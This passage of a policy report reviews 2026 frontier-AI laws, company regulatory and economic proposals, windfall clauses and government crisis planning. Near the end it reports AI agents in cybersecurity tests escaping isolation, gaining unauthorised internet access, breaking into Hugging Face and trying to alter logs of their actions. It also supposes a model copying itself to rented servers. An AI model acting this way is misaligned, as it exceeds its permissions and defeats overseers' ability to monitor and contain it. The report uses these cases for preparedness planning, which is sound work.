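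Ensuring the auditor's independence is a harder problem. Illinois bars companies and their auditors from having a financial interest in each other and from tying payment to the audit's result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

The other common objection is cost, and critics usually warn that only the largest firms can afford to comply. The revenue threshold answers much of this, because a company with revenue below $500 million needs neither a plan nor an audit. For a company just above the threshold, though, an audit costs a larger share of revenue than it does for Google. Latham & Watkins expects that, apart from the audit, companies already complying in California and New York will need only modest changes for Illinois.

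OpenAI and Anthropic both backed SB 315. Anthropic's concerns also helped shape later amendments that clarified auditors' qualifications and the protection of proprietary information, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Anthropic's support is good evidence that the audits are workable for a company like it, but weaker evidence that they are strict enough.

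### Anthropic's aviation model

No American statute described so far lets a regulator stop a release because the model is dangerous. The European Commission has that power under Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets it require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argues that the United States should require frontier models, like aeroplanes, to go through technical testing and auditing, and that the government should block or reverse the release of those that fall short. Anthropic had previously asked only for transparency, because it thought the form of the risks was still unclear.

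The company's *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) turns this into a proposal for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would test for biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Each would publish a risk report every six months, certify every year that it had followed its own safety plan, and report incidents within 15 days. Theft of a model's weights would count as an incident even if no one was hurt. Companies would also have to guard against both disloyal staff and outside thieves, hire testers to attack their defences, and tell the government what kinds of weakness the testers found.

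Within six months of the law's passage, every covered developer would have to start working with at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models, question the company and publish a review, including any disagreement about the level of risk. Anthropic recognises that companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator. It suggests that the government explore licensing evaluators, rate them, and assign highly rated ones to companies at random, paid from a common industry fund. Random assignment and pooled funding would deal with the conflict of interest much better than the Illinois rules do, but the framework only suggests them.

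The power to block a release is the least settled part, and Anthropic offers several options for it. An agency could act if the required reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access, or if either the company's or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. One optional check on the agency would make it go to court first, and another would prevent it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

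Even with both safeguards, this system would be much less strict than aviation regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies a new airliner before it carries passengers. Anthropic's framework does not require the evaluator to finish before the model is released, and if the agency thought both the company and its evaluator were wrong, it might have no grounds to act. The framework also does not name the agency. Some limits on the agency's power are reasonable, because a regulator with unlimited discretion over releases could favour one company or punish another. But the boldest promise in Amodei's essay depends on choices that the framework leaves to Congress.

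Anthropic stands to benefit from these rules. It already publishes risk reports and system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and tests, so rivals that publish less would face more new work. The framework would also create channels for reporting "distillation", in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on the outputs of an expensive one. Such reporting would protect Anthropic's revenue as well as public safety.

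Fines would also rise with a company's worldwide revenue, and following the rules would not give it immunity from lawsuits. A separate Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), is more favorable to developers. As introduced in February, it would shield a developer from liability for critical harms that the developer did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

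### OpenAI's blueprint and the White House order

OpenAI wants the government to test models before release but not to decide whether they are released. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would assign this testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that already has testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI published the paper within a day of President Trump's executive order on AI innovation and security, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders that week (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

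Under the order, companies choose whether to give the government early access to their models. OpenAI's blueprint would make evaluation compulsory for the most capable models, but only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. It gives no date for that and no threshold for "most capable".

The order provides for a 30-day review, according to Digital Applied (2026), whereas OpenAI asks Congress to set a time limit without suggesting one. OpenAI also proposes that a company be allowed to release its model without penalty if CAISI misses the deadline because it lacks staff or hardware. If Congress underfunded CAISI, it would therefore be allowing companies to release untested models.

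Neither arrangement gives CAISI a veto. In OpenAI's version, CAISI recommends changes, and the company publishes the findings along with its response. This improves on a voluntary review because a company that ignored a serious warning would have to do so publicly. But it would not stop a company willing to bear the criticism.

Besides the review, the blueprint calls for yearly compliance audits, incident reports, security for unreleased weights, whistleblower protections, and periodic outside assessments of how far AI is improving itself inside each company. It also asks Congress to make CAISI permanent and fund it, with a director who reports to a senior Cabinet member. An executive order can't appropriate money, and the next president can revoke it. On the earlier test of specificity, OpenAI is clearer about which agency acts and Anthropic is clearer about which companies are covered and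 what they must publish, but neither supplies a budget.

OpenAI would fairly clearly benefit from a single national rulebook and a government evaluation that could not block its products. Federal agencies would have to avoid frontier systems that lack a recognised safety evaluation, which would favour companies that already have an agreement with CAISI over newcomers. In 2023, according to CSIS, OpenAI called for licensing powerful models.

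The government has intervened even without a formal veto. On 12 June it used an export-control directive to block people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners and are poorly suited to judging whether a model is safe. Companies that fear an arbitrary regulator might do better under a narrow power to block models, with published grounds and a right of appeal.

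### One model under seven regimes

Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and plans to release it in March 2028, when all three state laws will be fully in force. Tests show that the model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The company adds filters that stop most such requests, and its safety plan permits release with the filters in place. Two weeks after the release, someone steals the model's weights. Nobody has been hurt so far. The table assumes that Congress has enacted each company's proposal as written and that the June 2026 order is still in effect.

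| Regime | Before release | After the theft |
|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a summary of the test results; no approval needed | No report due |
| New York | The same, with a disclosure statement on file | No report due |
| Illinois | The same as New York; an auditor later checks whether the company kept to its plan | No report due |
| EU | Evaluate the model and reduce the risk | Report within five days under the code; the Commission can order a recall and fine the company up to $60 million for breaches |
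| Anthropic's framework | Publish the test results; an evaluator reviews the company's risk report, possibly after release | Report within 15 days; if the evaluator finds a significant risk, the agency can seek fines or restrictions |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Submit the model to CAISI and publish the findings; the company decides | Report, with no deadline given |
| June 2026 order | Offer the model for a 30-day review, or decline | Outside the review, which covers the period before release |

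The company could lawfully release the model in all three states, even though its own tests had found the danger the laws address. If its plan had ruled out such a release, the states could fine it for not following the plan.

Small changes in the facts would change which rules apply. If its revenue were $400 million, the company would need no safety plan in any of the three states. If it had used 9 × 10^25 operations, none of the three state laws would apply, whatever the model could do, but the European rules and Anthropic's framework still would. In May 2026, CSIS counted only three models above 10^26 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, based on estimates from Epoch AI, a research group. Compute thresholds also become outdated, as the first section explained.

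### States against Washington

Federal politicians have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. That December, President Trump issued an executive order to create a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the dispute has returned to Congress, which can override ("pre-empt") state laws.

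In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would pre-empt state laws for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours and labour unions opposed it. A safety group complained that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a different draft, which would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

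The usual argument for pre-emption, that companies cannot cope with different rules in different states, is currently weak for frontier safety. The three state laws are so alike that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard, and a company can satisfy the incident rules in all three by meeting the shortest deadline. Each state also lets a company follow federal incident-reporting rules instead, if those are at least as strict, though Illinois also requires equivalent audits.

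OpenAI's better argument for federal action is that the federal government has classified intelligence and expertise in biological and nuclear weapons that no private company can match. State governments probably can't match these either. This is a good reason to build a federal regulator, but a much weaker reason to remove state laws before that regulator exists.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about when federal law should override state laws on frontier safety. OpenAI wants Congress to override them as part of a comprehensive federal framework. Anthropic opposes pre-emption unless the federal regime at least matches the strongest measures in Anthropic's own proposal, and even then would limit it to the functions that Congress takes over. If Congress froze state laws for three years from early 2027, the freeze would cover the first two rounds of Illinois audits. Unless federal audits had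 begun by then, no American law would require an outsider to check whether these companies were following their own safety plans.

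## Policies for jobs, income and taxation

The laws in the previous section don't address job losses, which a model can cause even if it passes every safety test. Two of the fuller proposals for dealing with job losses come from AI companies. In June 2026, alongside its testing proposal, Anthropic (2026) published an *Economic Policy Framework* that matches policy measures to the US unemployment rate. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), first released in April, is a looser collection of ideas that the company calls "intentionally early and exploratory".

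### Why the proposals come in stages

Most economic plans for AI start with measurement, then slow or cushion job losses, and replace wages on a large scale only if work becomes permanently scarce. Amodei's June essay follows this order. He accepts that the second stage will waste some money because he expects growth from AI to cover the cost.

Policies would be introduced in stages mainly because nobody knows how many jobs AI will eliminate, or for how long. A temporary shock calls for temporary help, but some of that help could make matters worse if demand for human labour fell permanently. Wage insurance, for example, tops up the pay of people who take a lower-paid job, so it does nothing for people who can't find work. Anthropic expects to phase out some of its early measures if the fall is permanent, because they tie income to having a job.

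Cost is another reason. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, and the federal government collects a little over $5 trillion. Few legislators would vote for that with unemployment at 4.3%, the rate Fortune (2026) reported when Anthropic's framework appeared.

Some measures take years to set up, so work on them has to start before anyone knows whether they will be needed. Many US states still run unemployment insurance on old software. During the pandemic, they took months to carry out emergency extensions and paid out billions of dollars improperly. If a state waits until unemployment reaches 10% to replace its software, the new system will not be ready in time.

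### What the two companies have specified

Anthropic has three tiers: unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, and above historical peaks. It doesn't say which peak it means for the top tier, and US unemployment reached almost 15% in April 2020 and about 25% in 1933. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* includes safety nets that expand when disruption exceeds "defined thresholds", but OpenAI doesn't define any.

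| Instrument | Most definite terms so far | Trigger | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better statistics | More survey funding, reporting by AI companies, a small government tracking unit | None; start now | Not given |
| Wage insurance | Capped and temporary; no rate, cap or duration | About 5% unemployment | Government |
| Tax credits for keeping staff | Several years, for moving workers into substantially different roles; no rate | About 5% | Lost tax revenue |
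| Retraining grants | Courses linked to employers with vacancies; no amount | About 5% | Not given |
| Capital accounts | Eventual coverage of all working-age adults; no deposit size | About 5%, but meant to start early | Partly shares in AI companies |
| Longer unemployment insurance | Automatic and uniform across states; no length | About 10% | Not given |
| Public wealth fund | Every citizen gets a stake; no size | None from OpenAI; record unemployment for Anthropic | OpenAI leaves it to policymakers and companies |
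| Basic income | Only a name | Record unemployment | New taxes |
| Taxes on capital or AI use | A list of candidates; no rates | None from OpenAI; record unemployment for Anthropic | Raises money itself |

Anthropic's unemployment rates are almost the only numbers in either plan. The company says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies for its top tier. Most of the money the companies have promised is for research and pilots. Anthropic has committed $200 million to economic research and $150 million to fellowships, while the OpenAI Foundation is starting with $250 million for grants and its own work. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 independent projects that will develop or challenge the April ideas.

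### The 2026 labour evidence and the choice of trigger

Some of the best recent evidence comes from the payroll company ADP, and this supports the case for improving official statistics first. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP records covering millions of US workers through June 2026. It ranks occupations by their exposure to AI and tracks how employment has changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

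They found no economy-wide loss of jobs. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them. The declines are mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and they remain when the researchers exclude technology firms or account for rising interest rates, which makes AI a plausible cause. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and the gaps are larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore call their results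 descriptive rather than causal.

Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, starting in 2022, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford.

This is a problem for a plan that relies on the national unemployment rate, because the rate would barely change. Suppose four million young Americans worked in exposed occupations. An 11% fall in their employment would mean 440,000 fewer jobs, which would raise the unemployment rate by about a quarter of a percentage point if everyone affected looked for work. The rise would be smaller if some stayed at university or stopped looking, because the official rate excludes them.

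Anthropic's own forecasts raise the same problem. Its *What will our economic future look like?* models how AI might affect the US economy. In the middle scenario, employment in cognitive occupations falls 3.9% from its mid-2026 level by 2030, yet unemployment reaches only 4.6%, which is below the lowest of the company's three tiers.

Ten per cent is a very high threshold. US unemployment reached it for only one month in the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, and existing law extends benefits in some states at 6.5%. Anthropic also advises governments to watch wages, underemployment, labour force participation and labour's share of national income, but it sets no thresholds for them.

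Hiring of young people in exposed occupations would give an earlier warning, but with some false alarms. How much a false alarm matters depends on the policy. People who lose their jobs need income whatever the cause, so unemployment insurance can respond to any large fall in employment. A tax on automation is harder to justify without evidence that automation is causing the job losses. OpenAI suggests limiting one package of benefits to particular industries, but people who lose jobs in other industries need income too. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* compares that limit to the restrictive eligibility rules of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct federal programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition.

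### Wage insurance

Anthropic gives no rate or cap for wage insurance, so this example assumes that the government pays half of a displaced worker's drop in yearly pay for two years, up to $10,000 a year. A worker whose pay falls from $80,000 to $50,000 would get $15,000 a year without the cap. With it, the worker gets $10,000, for a total income of $60,000. For 100,000 such workers, the government would pay $1 billion a year, or $2 billion over the two years, before administrative costs. Without the cap, it would pay $3 billion over the two years. Anthropic's $350 million would cover 17,500 of these workers for two years under the capped rule.

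Trade Adjustment Assistance included a less generous version. It paid half the difference between old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years, to workers aged 50 or over who earned no more than $50,000 in the new job. The worker in the example, if old enough, would have reached the $10,000 limit in eight months.

In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Hyman and colleagues studied that programme by comparing people on either side of its age limit. Those who qualified returned to work sooner, and the government recovered the cost by paying less in unemployment benefits and collecting more in tax. Anthropic cites this result but adds that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. The Canadian trial, which Bloom and colleagues reported in 2001, offered displaced workers 75% of lost earnings for up to two years if they found full-time work within 26 weeks. This offer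 was more generous but had only a small effect on employment.

Economists also worry that wage insurance encourages people to take the first job available, and that employers who know about the subsidy will offer lower wages. Current evidence suggests a bigger problem, which is that wage insurance only covers people who have already earned a wage, and many of those who seem to be losing out are 23-year-olds who have not yet been hired.

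### Paying companies to keep or retrain people

Tax credits for keeping staff have a similar problem. A company that gets a credit for its existing employees has no new reason to recruit a graduate, and may have less room for one. The credits can preserve jobs during a shock, but Anthropic accepts that they can also prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud. Some of the money would go to employers who would have kept their staff anyway. Tax officials would also have to decide when a new role is "substantially different" from the old one, which gives companies a reason to rename jobs. OpenAI's version, according to *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) on the progress.org wiki, is a wage-linked incentive modelled on existing research tax credits, and it too has no rate.

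Traditional government retraining programmes have often disappointed, while shorter courses connected to specific employers and sectors have significantly raised participants' incomes. Many of the successful programmes screened their applicants, so courses open to everyone may not produce the same gains. The courses also prepare people for jobs that are in demand now, some of which AI may take over next. Siddarth and Zaremba, writing on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, acknowledge the mixed evidence and want to fund other help alongside retraining, including easier access to unemployment insurance.

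One of the more specific proposals, and one of the smallest, comes from Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group. She points out that American companies can immediately deduct the cost of AI systems but face tighter limits on deducting training. According to AI News, she would let companies deduct the full cost of job-related training immediately and would remove the $5,250 limit on tax-free help with employees' education. Congress could do this by amending the tax code, without creating a new agency or waiting for unemployment to reach a set level. The changes would help people who already have an employer willing to train them.

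### Accounts, wealth funds and basic income

Anthropic's most ambitious proposal for the lowest tier is to give every American some capital. The federal government already funds investment accounts for newborns. Anthropic would make these permanent, extend them first to young adults entering work and to workers in occupations exposed to AI, and let people withdraw money to retrain or move.

The accounts would grow slowly. A $1,000 deposit earning 7% a year would be worth about $1,400 after five years and $3,400 after eighteen. Anthropic recognises this and says the accounts would have to accompany direct income support. It also wants the accounts, which can currently hold only index funds, to be able to hold stakes in AI companies. This would let more people share in the industry's gains, but it would also create demand for AI companies' shares and give voters a financial interest in protecting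 their profits. For a family with little other wealth, an index fund is probably the safer choice.

A public wealth fund would pool the investments instead. OpenAI proposes a national fund that would buy long-term assets in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Gardels observes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that the company does not say where the initial money would come from. This is a serious omission, since the funds in Norway and Alaska exist because the law gives them a share of oil revenue.

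Sam Altman has separately suggested financing such a fund by requiring companies above a certain valuation to hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year. A company worth $1 trillion would contribute $25 billion in the first year, or about $75 per American. If the fund sold nothing, it would own between a fifth and a quarter of that company after ten years. The levy would raise modest sums for citizens at first while transferring a great deal of corporate control to whoever ran the fund, which Altman's formula does not specify.

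Basic income is the simplest way to replace lost wages, but Anthropic's framework lists it only as a candidate for further research. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) provides some good trial evidence on how it affects work. The American experiment, which Altman helped to fund, gave 1,000 low-income people $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Those who received the larger sum worked one to two hours a week less than the others. This weakens the objection that people would stop working, although it confirms that they would work a little less. The experiment could not show what would happen to prices and wages if everyone received the money, or how people would respond when jobs were scarce. If AI made most labour unnecessary, a small drop in working hours would hardly matter, and the main difficulty would be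 raising the money.

### Taxing capital instead of labour

Anthropic argues that the current tax system would raise a shrinking share of national income if AI moved income from workers to owners, because the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital. Suppose workers receive $60 of an economy's $100 income and are taxed at 30%, while owners receive $40 and are taxed at 15%. The government collects $24. If income grows to $150 but workers receive only $50 and owners receive $100, the government collects $30. Revenue has fallen from 24% to 20% of national income, while many more people need help.

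The obvious response is to tax capital more. Anthropic and OpenAI both name possible taxes, but neither proposes a rate. Anthropic lists higher capital gains taxes, broad consumption taxes, and levies on AI use measured by computing power, revenue or tokens (the small chunks of text that language models process). OpenAI mentions taxes on the capital gains of the highest earners, corporate income, sustained returns from AI and "automated labor".

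The usual economic objection to taxing capital is that it discourages investment, and AI companies can build their next data centre in another country. Another disadvantage of taxes on AI use is that they fall on a hospital that uses AI to find tumours as well as on a company that uses it to replace clerks. Taxing unusually high profits would do less harm if the profits came from market power, but if they were the reward for a risky investment, the tax would discourage similar investments. It is often hard to tell which kind of profit a company is earning.

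*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines several long-term scenarios because the size and timing of the changes from AI are uncertain. Siddarth and Zaremba suggest that tax rates could adjust automatically to indicators such as labour's share of income. This seems sensible, since a formula that Congress passed in advance would not require another vote during a crisis, but nobody at either company has written one yet.

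### The windfall clause

The most precise formula in this area is for a voluntary payment. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed that AI companies sign a binding contract to give away part of their profits if those profits became enormous. The amount would depend on yearly pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. As with income tax, each rate would apply only to the profit within its bracket.

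| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate within the bracket | Share of all profit owed at the top of the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | About 18% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | About 47% |

For example, O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is about $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit.

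The second bracket is low because a company that had made small payments for years would find it hard to claim later that it had never meant to be bound, and because the people distributing the money would have had some practice. When the report came out, only the Saudi state oil company, Aramco, earned enough to reach that bracket. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has since reached it too, with a pre-tax profit of about $120 billion in 2024, but it would have owed less than $100 million.

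A company's directors might worry that shareholders would sue them for promising so much. In a shorter paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) answer that American courts judge such a decision by its expected cost when the directors made it. They assume a 1% chance of the $5 trillion profit, with payments continuing forever, and discount future costs at roughly 10% a year. On those assumptions, the promise's expected cost in 2019 is about $650 million, around 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

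This argument gets weaker as AI improves and a windfall becomes more likely. With a 10% chance of the windfall, the same promise would cost $6.5 billion. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) likewise notes that companies give up little expected revenue by joining while a windfall is still remote. In its model, the clause could also improve safety, because each company has less to gain from winning a race to build advanced AI if every company has pledged part of the windfall.

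Many people would prefer a government tax on windfall profits, and O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a tax may be better overall. But a clause needs only a company's agreement, and it could send money to poorer countries, which would probably get little from a national tax. O'Keefe and colleagues are less sure how to stop companies from evading the clause. They also leave open who would distribute the money and to whom, and they describe their brackets as a sketch rather than a firm proposal.

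No AI company appears to have put a windfall clause in its charter. OpenAI, which helped to fund the 2020 report, once had a similar arrangement. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign over OpenAI's restructuring, the company limited its first investors to a hundred times their investment and gave its nonprofit parent a right to all profits above the caps. The 2025 restructuring replaced the caps with ordinary shares. The clause has failed to attract signatories probably in large part because investors who expect enormous profits have the most to lose from a promise to give them away. Companies were under little pressure to sign when a windfall seemed remote, and signing would cost them far more now that it seems less remote.

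Companies have chosen promises that leave them more control. In October 2026, Anthropic pledged at least 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, and its founders have committed to give away 80% of their wealth. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, report that the fund is an entity within the company and still needed stockholders' approval, and that Anthropic had said little about which organisations it would support. The founders' pledge is voluntary and can legally be revoked (Canelakes, 2026, in Fortune, *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

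At Anthropic's valuation of close to $1 trillion earlier in 2026, a pledge of 5% of its shares would be worth about $50 billion. The windfall clause would require nothing until a company's yearly profits passed 0.1% of gross world product, so the pledge is far more generous in the near term. But once profits exceeded about 1.3% of gross world product, the clause would take more than 5% of them, and that percentage would rise as profits grew.

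## Emergency plans, defences and checks on government power

Income support helps people through slow economic change, but governments also need to prepare for sudden harm from AI, such as a blackout or an epidemic, including harm from models that no regulator has examined. The best models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by only a few months, and users can remove their safeguards. As protection against misuse, rules on frontier companies therefore mainly delay the spread of dangerous abilities, and someone has to use that delay to make those abilities less dangerous.

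### Avoiding, withstanding and repairing harm

Much of the thinking on this goes back to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 paper by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues. They define adaptation as reducing the harm that an AI capability is likely to do once it has spread to a given extent. Somebody develops the capability, it spreads, somebody misuses it, and the misuse causes an initial harm, which then has wider effects. Rules on developers act mostly on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the later ones by avoiding harmful use, defending against it or remedying its effects.

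Suppose criminals use a downloaded model to attack an electricity company. Avoidance means giving them less reason or opportunity to attack. Police can pursue them, and cloud companies can check who is renting large amounts of computing power, but neither is much use against a gang abroad that owns its hardware. Defence is more promising, because the electricity company can use an equally good model to find its own weaknesses first. Chan and colleagues think that attack and defence could keep pace with each other in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity. But a power grid is only partly digital, and some of its control equipment is too old to receive software fixes, so engineers have to replace it or disconnect it from the internet.

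If the attack succeeds anyway, the company has to restore power without its usual computers. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and staff restored it within about six hours, largely by going to substations and operating the breakers by hand. A company that had automated those jobs would probably have taken longer. Hospital generators, spare transformers and repair crews also help at this stage. They are just as useful after a storm, so they are worth funding even for a government that doubts most predictions about AI.

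Bernardi and colleagues want governments to keep assessing risks, choosing responses and carrying them out. This advice is sound but general. Mengesha (2026) objects in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that broad frameworks for adaptation don't specify how anyone would implement them.

### Planning without a forecast

Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact, then prepare for the ones at the top. Britain planned for influenza, which topped its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but it had not planned for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, as Covid-19 did. This method suits AI even less, because experts disagree enormously about what will happen and when. The assessment behind Britain's register also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risks expected to occur less than once in 100,000 years.

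Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, start instead from what a government would have to be able to do. They consider four kinds of crisis: loss of control of an AI system, a seizure of power, biological attacks that use AI, and cyber attacks that use AI. For each kind, they pick three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and look for scenarios that fit the different combinations. Their library has 28 scenarios. They also list 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a model already in use.

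For each scenario, a rater asks whether the capability would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. The rater then scores how much it would help and how much it would harm other people. Governments can apply different rules to the same scores. A cautious government might pick only capabilities with few side effects, while another might prepare for the very worst scenarios.

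In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of the 65 capabilities themselves, each at most twice. They judged that governments would usually need to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance. Existing institutions could handle part of a biological or cyber crisis. Some loss-of-control scenarios, however, required 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitute for any of them, which implies that a government lacking even one of the 12 could fail.

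Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. If that result held up, ministers could start work before they agreed on how likely a disaster was. But when the researchers counted only actions that could stop a crisis outright, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed model in 32%. Coordination seems to help in most crises but not enough to end them.

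This is weak evidence about priorities, and the researchers say the ranking is tentative. They chose the scenarios, capabilities and scores themselves, and covered only a fifth of the table. A full version would need several experts to make several judgements about each of 1,820 combinations. The method also doesn't show when a government should invest in a capability.

Their two main recommendations, which don't depend much on the scores, are that governments decide now which institution would lead in each kind of crisis, and check which of their contacts with AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators would work in an emergency. Both take few resources. In the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and the Covid-19 pandemic, officials built such networks of contacts during the crisis, when they had the least time.

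### Plans that fit together

Organisations' emergency plans can conflict. An AI company might assume that its cloud supplier will cut off a stolen model within an hour, while the supplier intends to wait for a court order. Mengesha calls this a coordination gap. AI companies' safety policies explain what would make a company hold back a model, but they give outsiders little idea of how the company would respond to a disaster already under way.

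He blames incentives more than oversight. A company that pays for standby staff or slows a release bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. A vague plan also gives managers more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. In experiments modelled on climate negotiations, players who did not know the threshold for catastrophe invested too little to avoid crossing it, even though they understood the stakes.

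Older industries have partial solutions. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time. Nuclear regulators share a scale for the severity of accidents, so they don't have to settle on terms during one. In the United States, each sector of critical infrastructure has a designated federal agency that brings the sector's companies together.

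Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry for AI. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for each one. A plan would give the threshold for acting, the action and the resources set aside for it. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts. It could reward good plans with lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and companies could post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

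The registry would reveal the disagreement between the AI company and its cloud supplier, provided both filed honest plans. This reliance on honesty is a weakness, and Mengesha recognises that organisations might file plans they can't or don't intend to carry out. Regular exercises would expose some of these. He doesn't name the authority, the law that would create it or a budget, so the proposal meets only part of the earlier test of specificity. But a basic version needs only scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises, and a government could try it without new legislation.

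### What a usable plan contains

A recent incident suggests what such a plan would have to cover. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI ran about 1,200 AI agents on cybersecurity tests in 2026. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they communicated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

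In a worse case, an unreleased model might copy itself to rented servers in several countries. A usable plan for that emergency needs at least five parts.

| Part | What it has to settle | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which signs of an escape start the response, and who can declare an emergency | State laws on frontier models mostly require reports of lost control only after death or injury |
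| Lead agency | Who takes charge in the first hour, and who takes over if the crisis changes | Britain has not named an owner for this planning across departments |
| Powers | Who can make cloud companies hand over records and switch off machines | California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made developers able to shut models down |
| Communications | Who warns companies, the public and other governments, including through any hotline | Mostly improvised |
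| Exercises | Who rehearses, how often, and who fixes the faults | Britain assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities in 2026, but lacks a set of AI scenarios |

No government appears to have published a plan with all five parts. Britain is probably closest, because it has a national system for checking whether departments could respond to a disaster. But its risk register treats AI as a long-term pressure rather than a possible emergency. In the United States, the 2025 AI Action Plan called for adding AI to the existing playbooks for cyber incidents, which would cover only one kind of crisis. An older American list of national capabilities is based on 15 scenarios from the 2000s, 12 of them about terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues warn that an AI plan would become outdated in the same way unless officials agreed beforehand on when to revise it.

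The new reporting laws make this more urgent, because a report helps only if the officials who receive it can work out what happened, contain the incident and repair the damage.

### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

Preparing for one danger can also help against another. Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could break much of the cryptography that protects bank logins and private messages. NIST began looking for replacements in 2016 and published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024.

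AI then exposed a different weakness in older cryptographic methods. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed that their researchers had separately found flaws in the mathematics underlying some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods. The flaws do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which already existed, so nobody had to invent a defence in a hurry.

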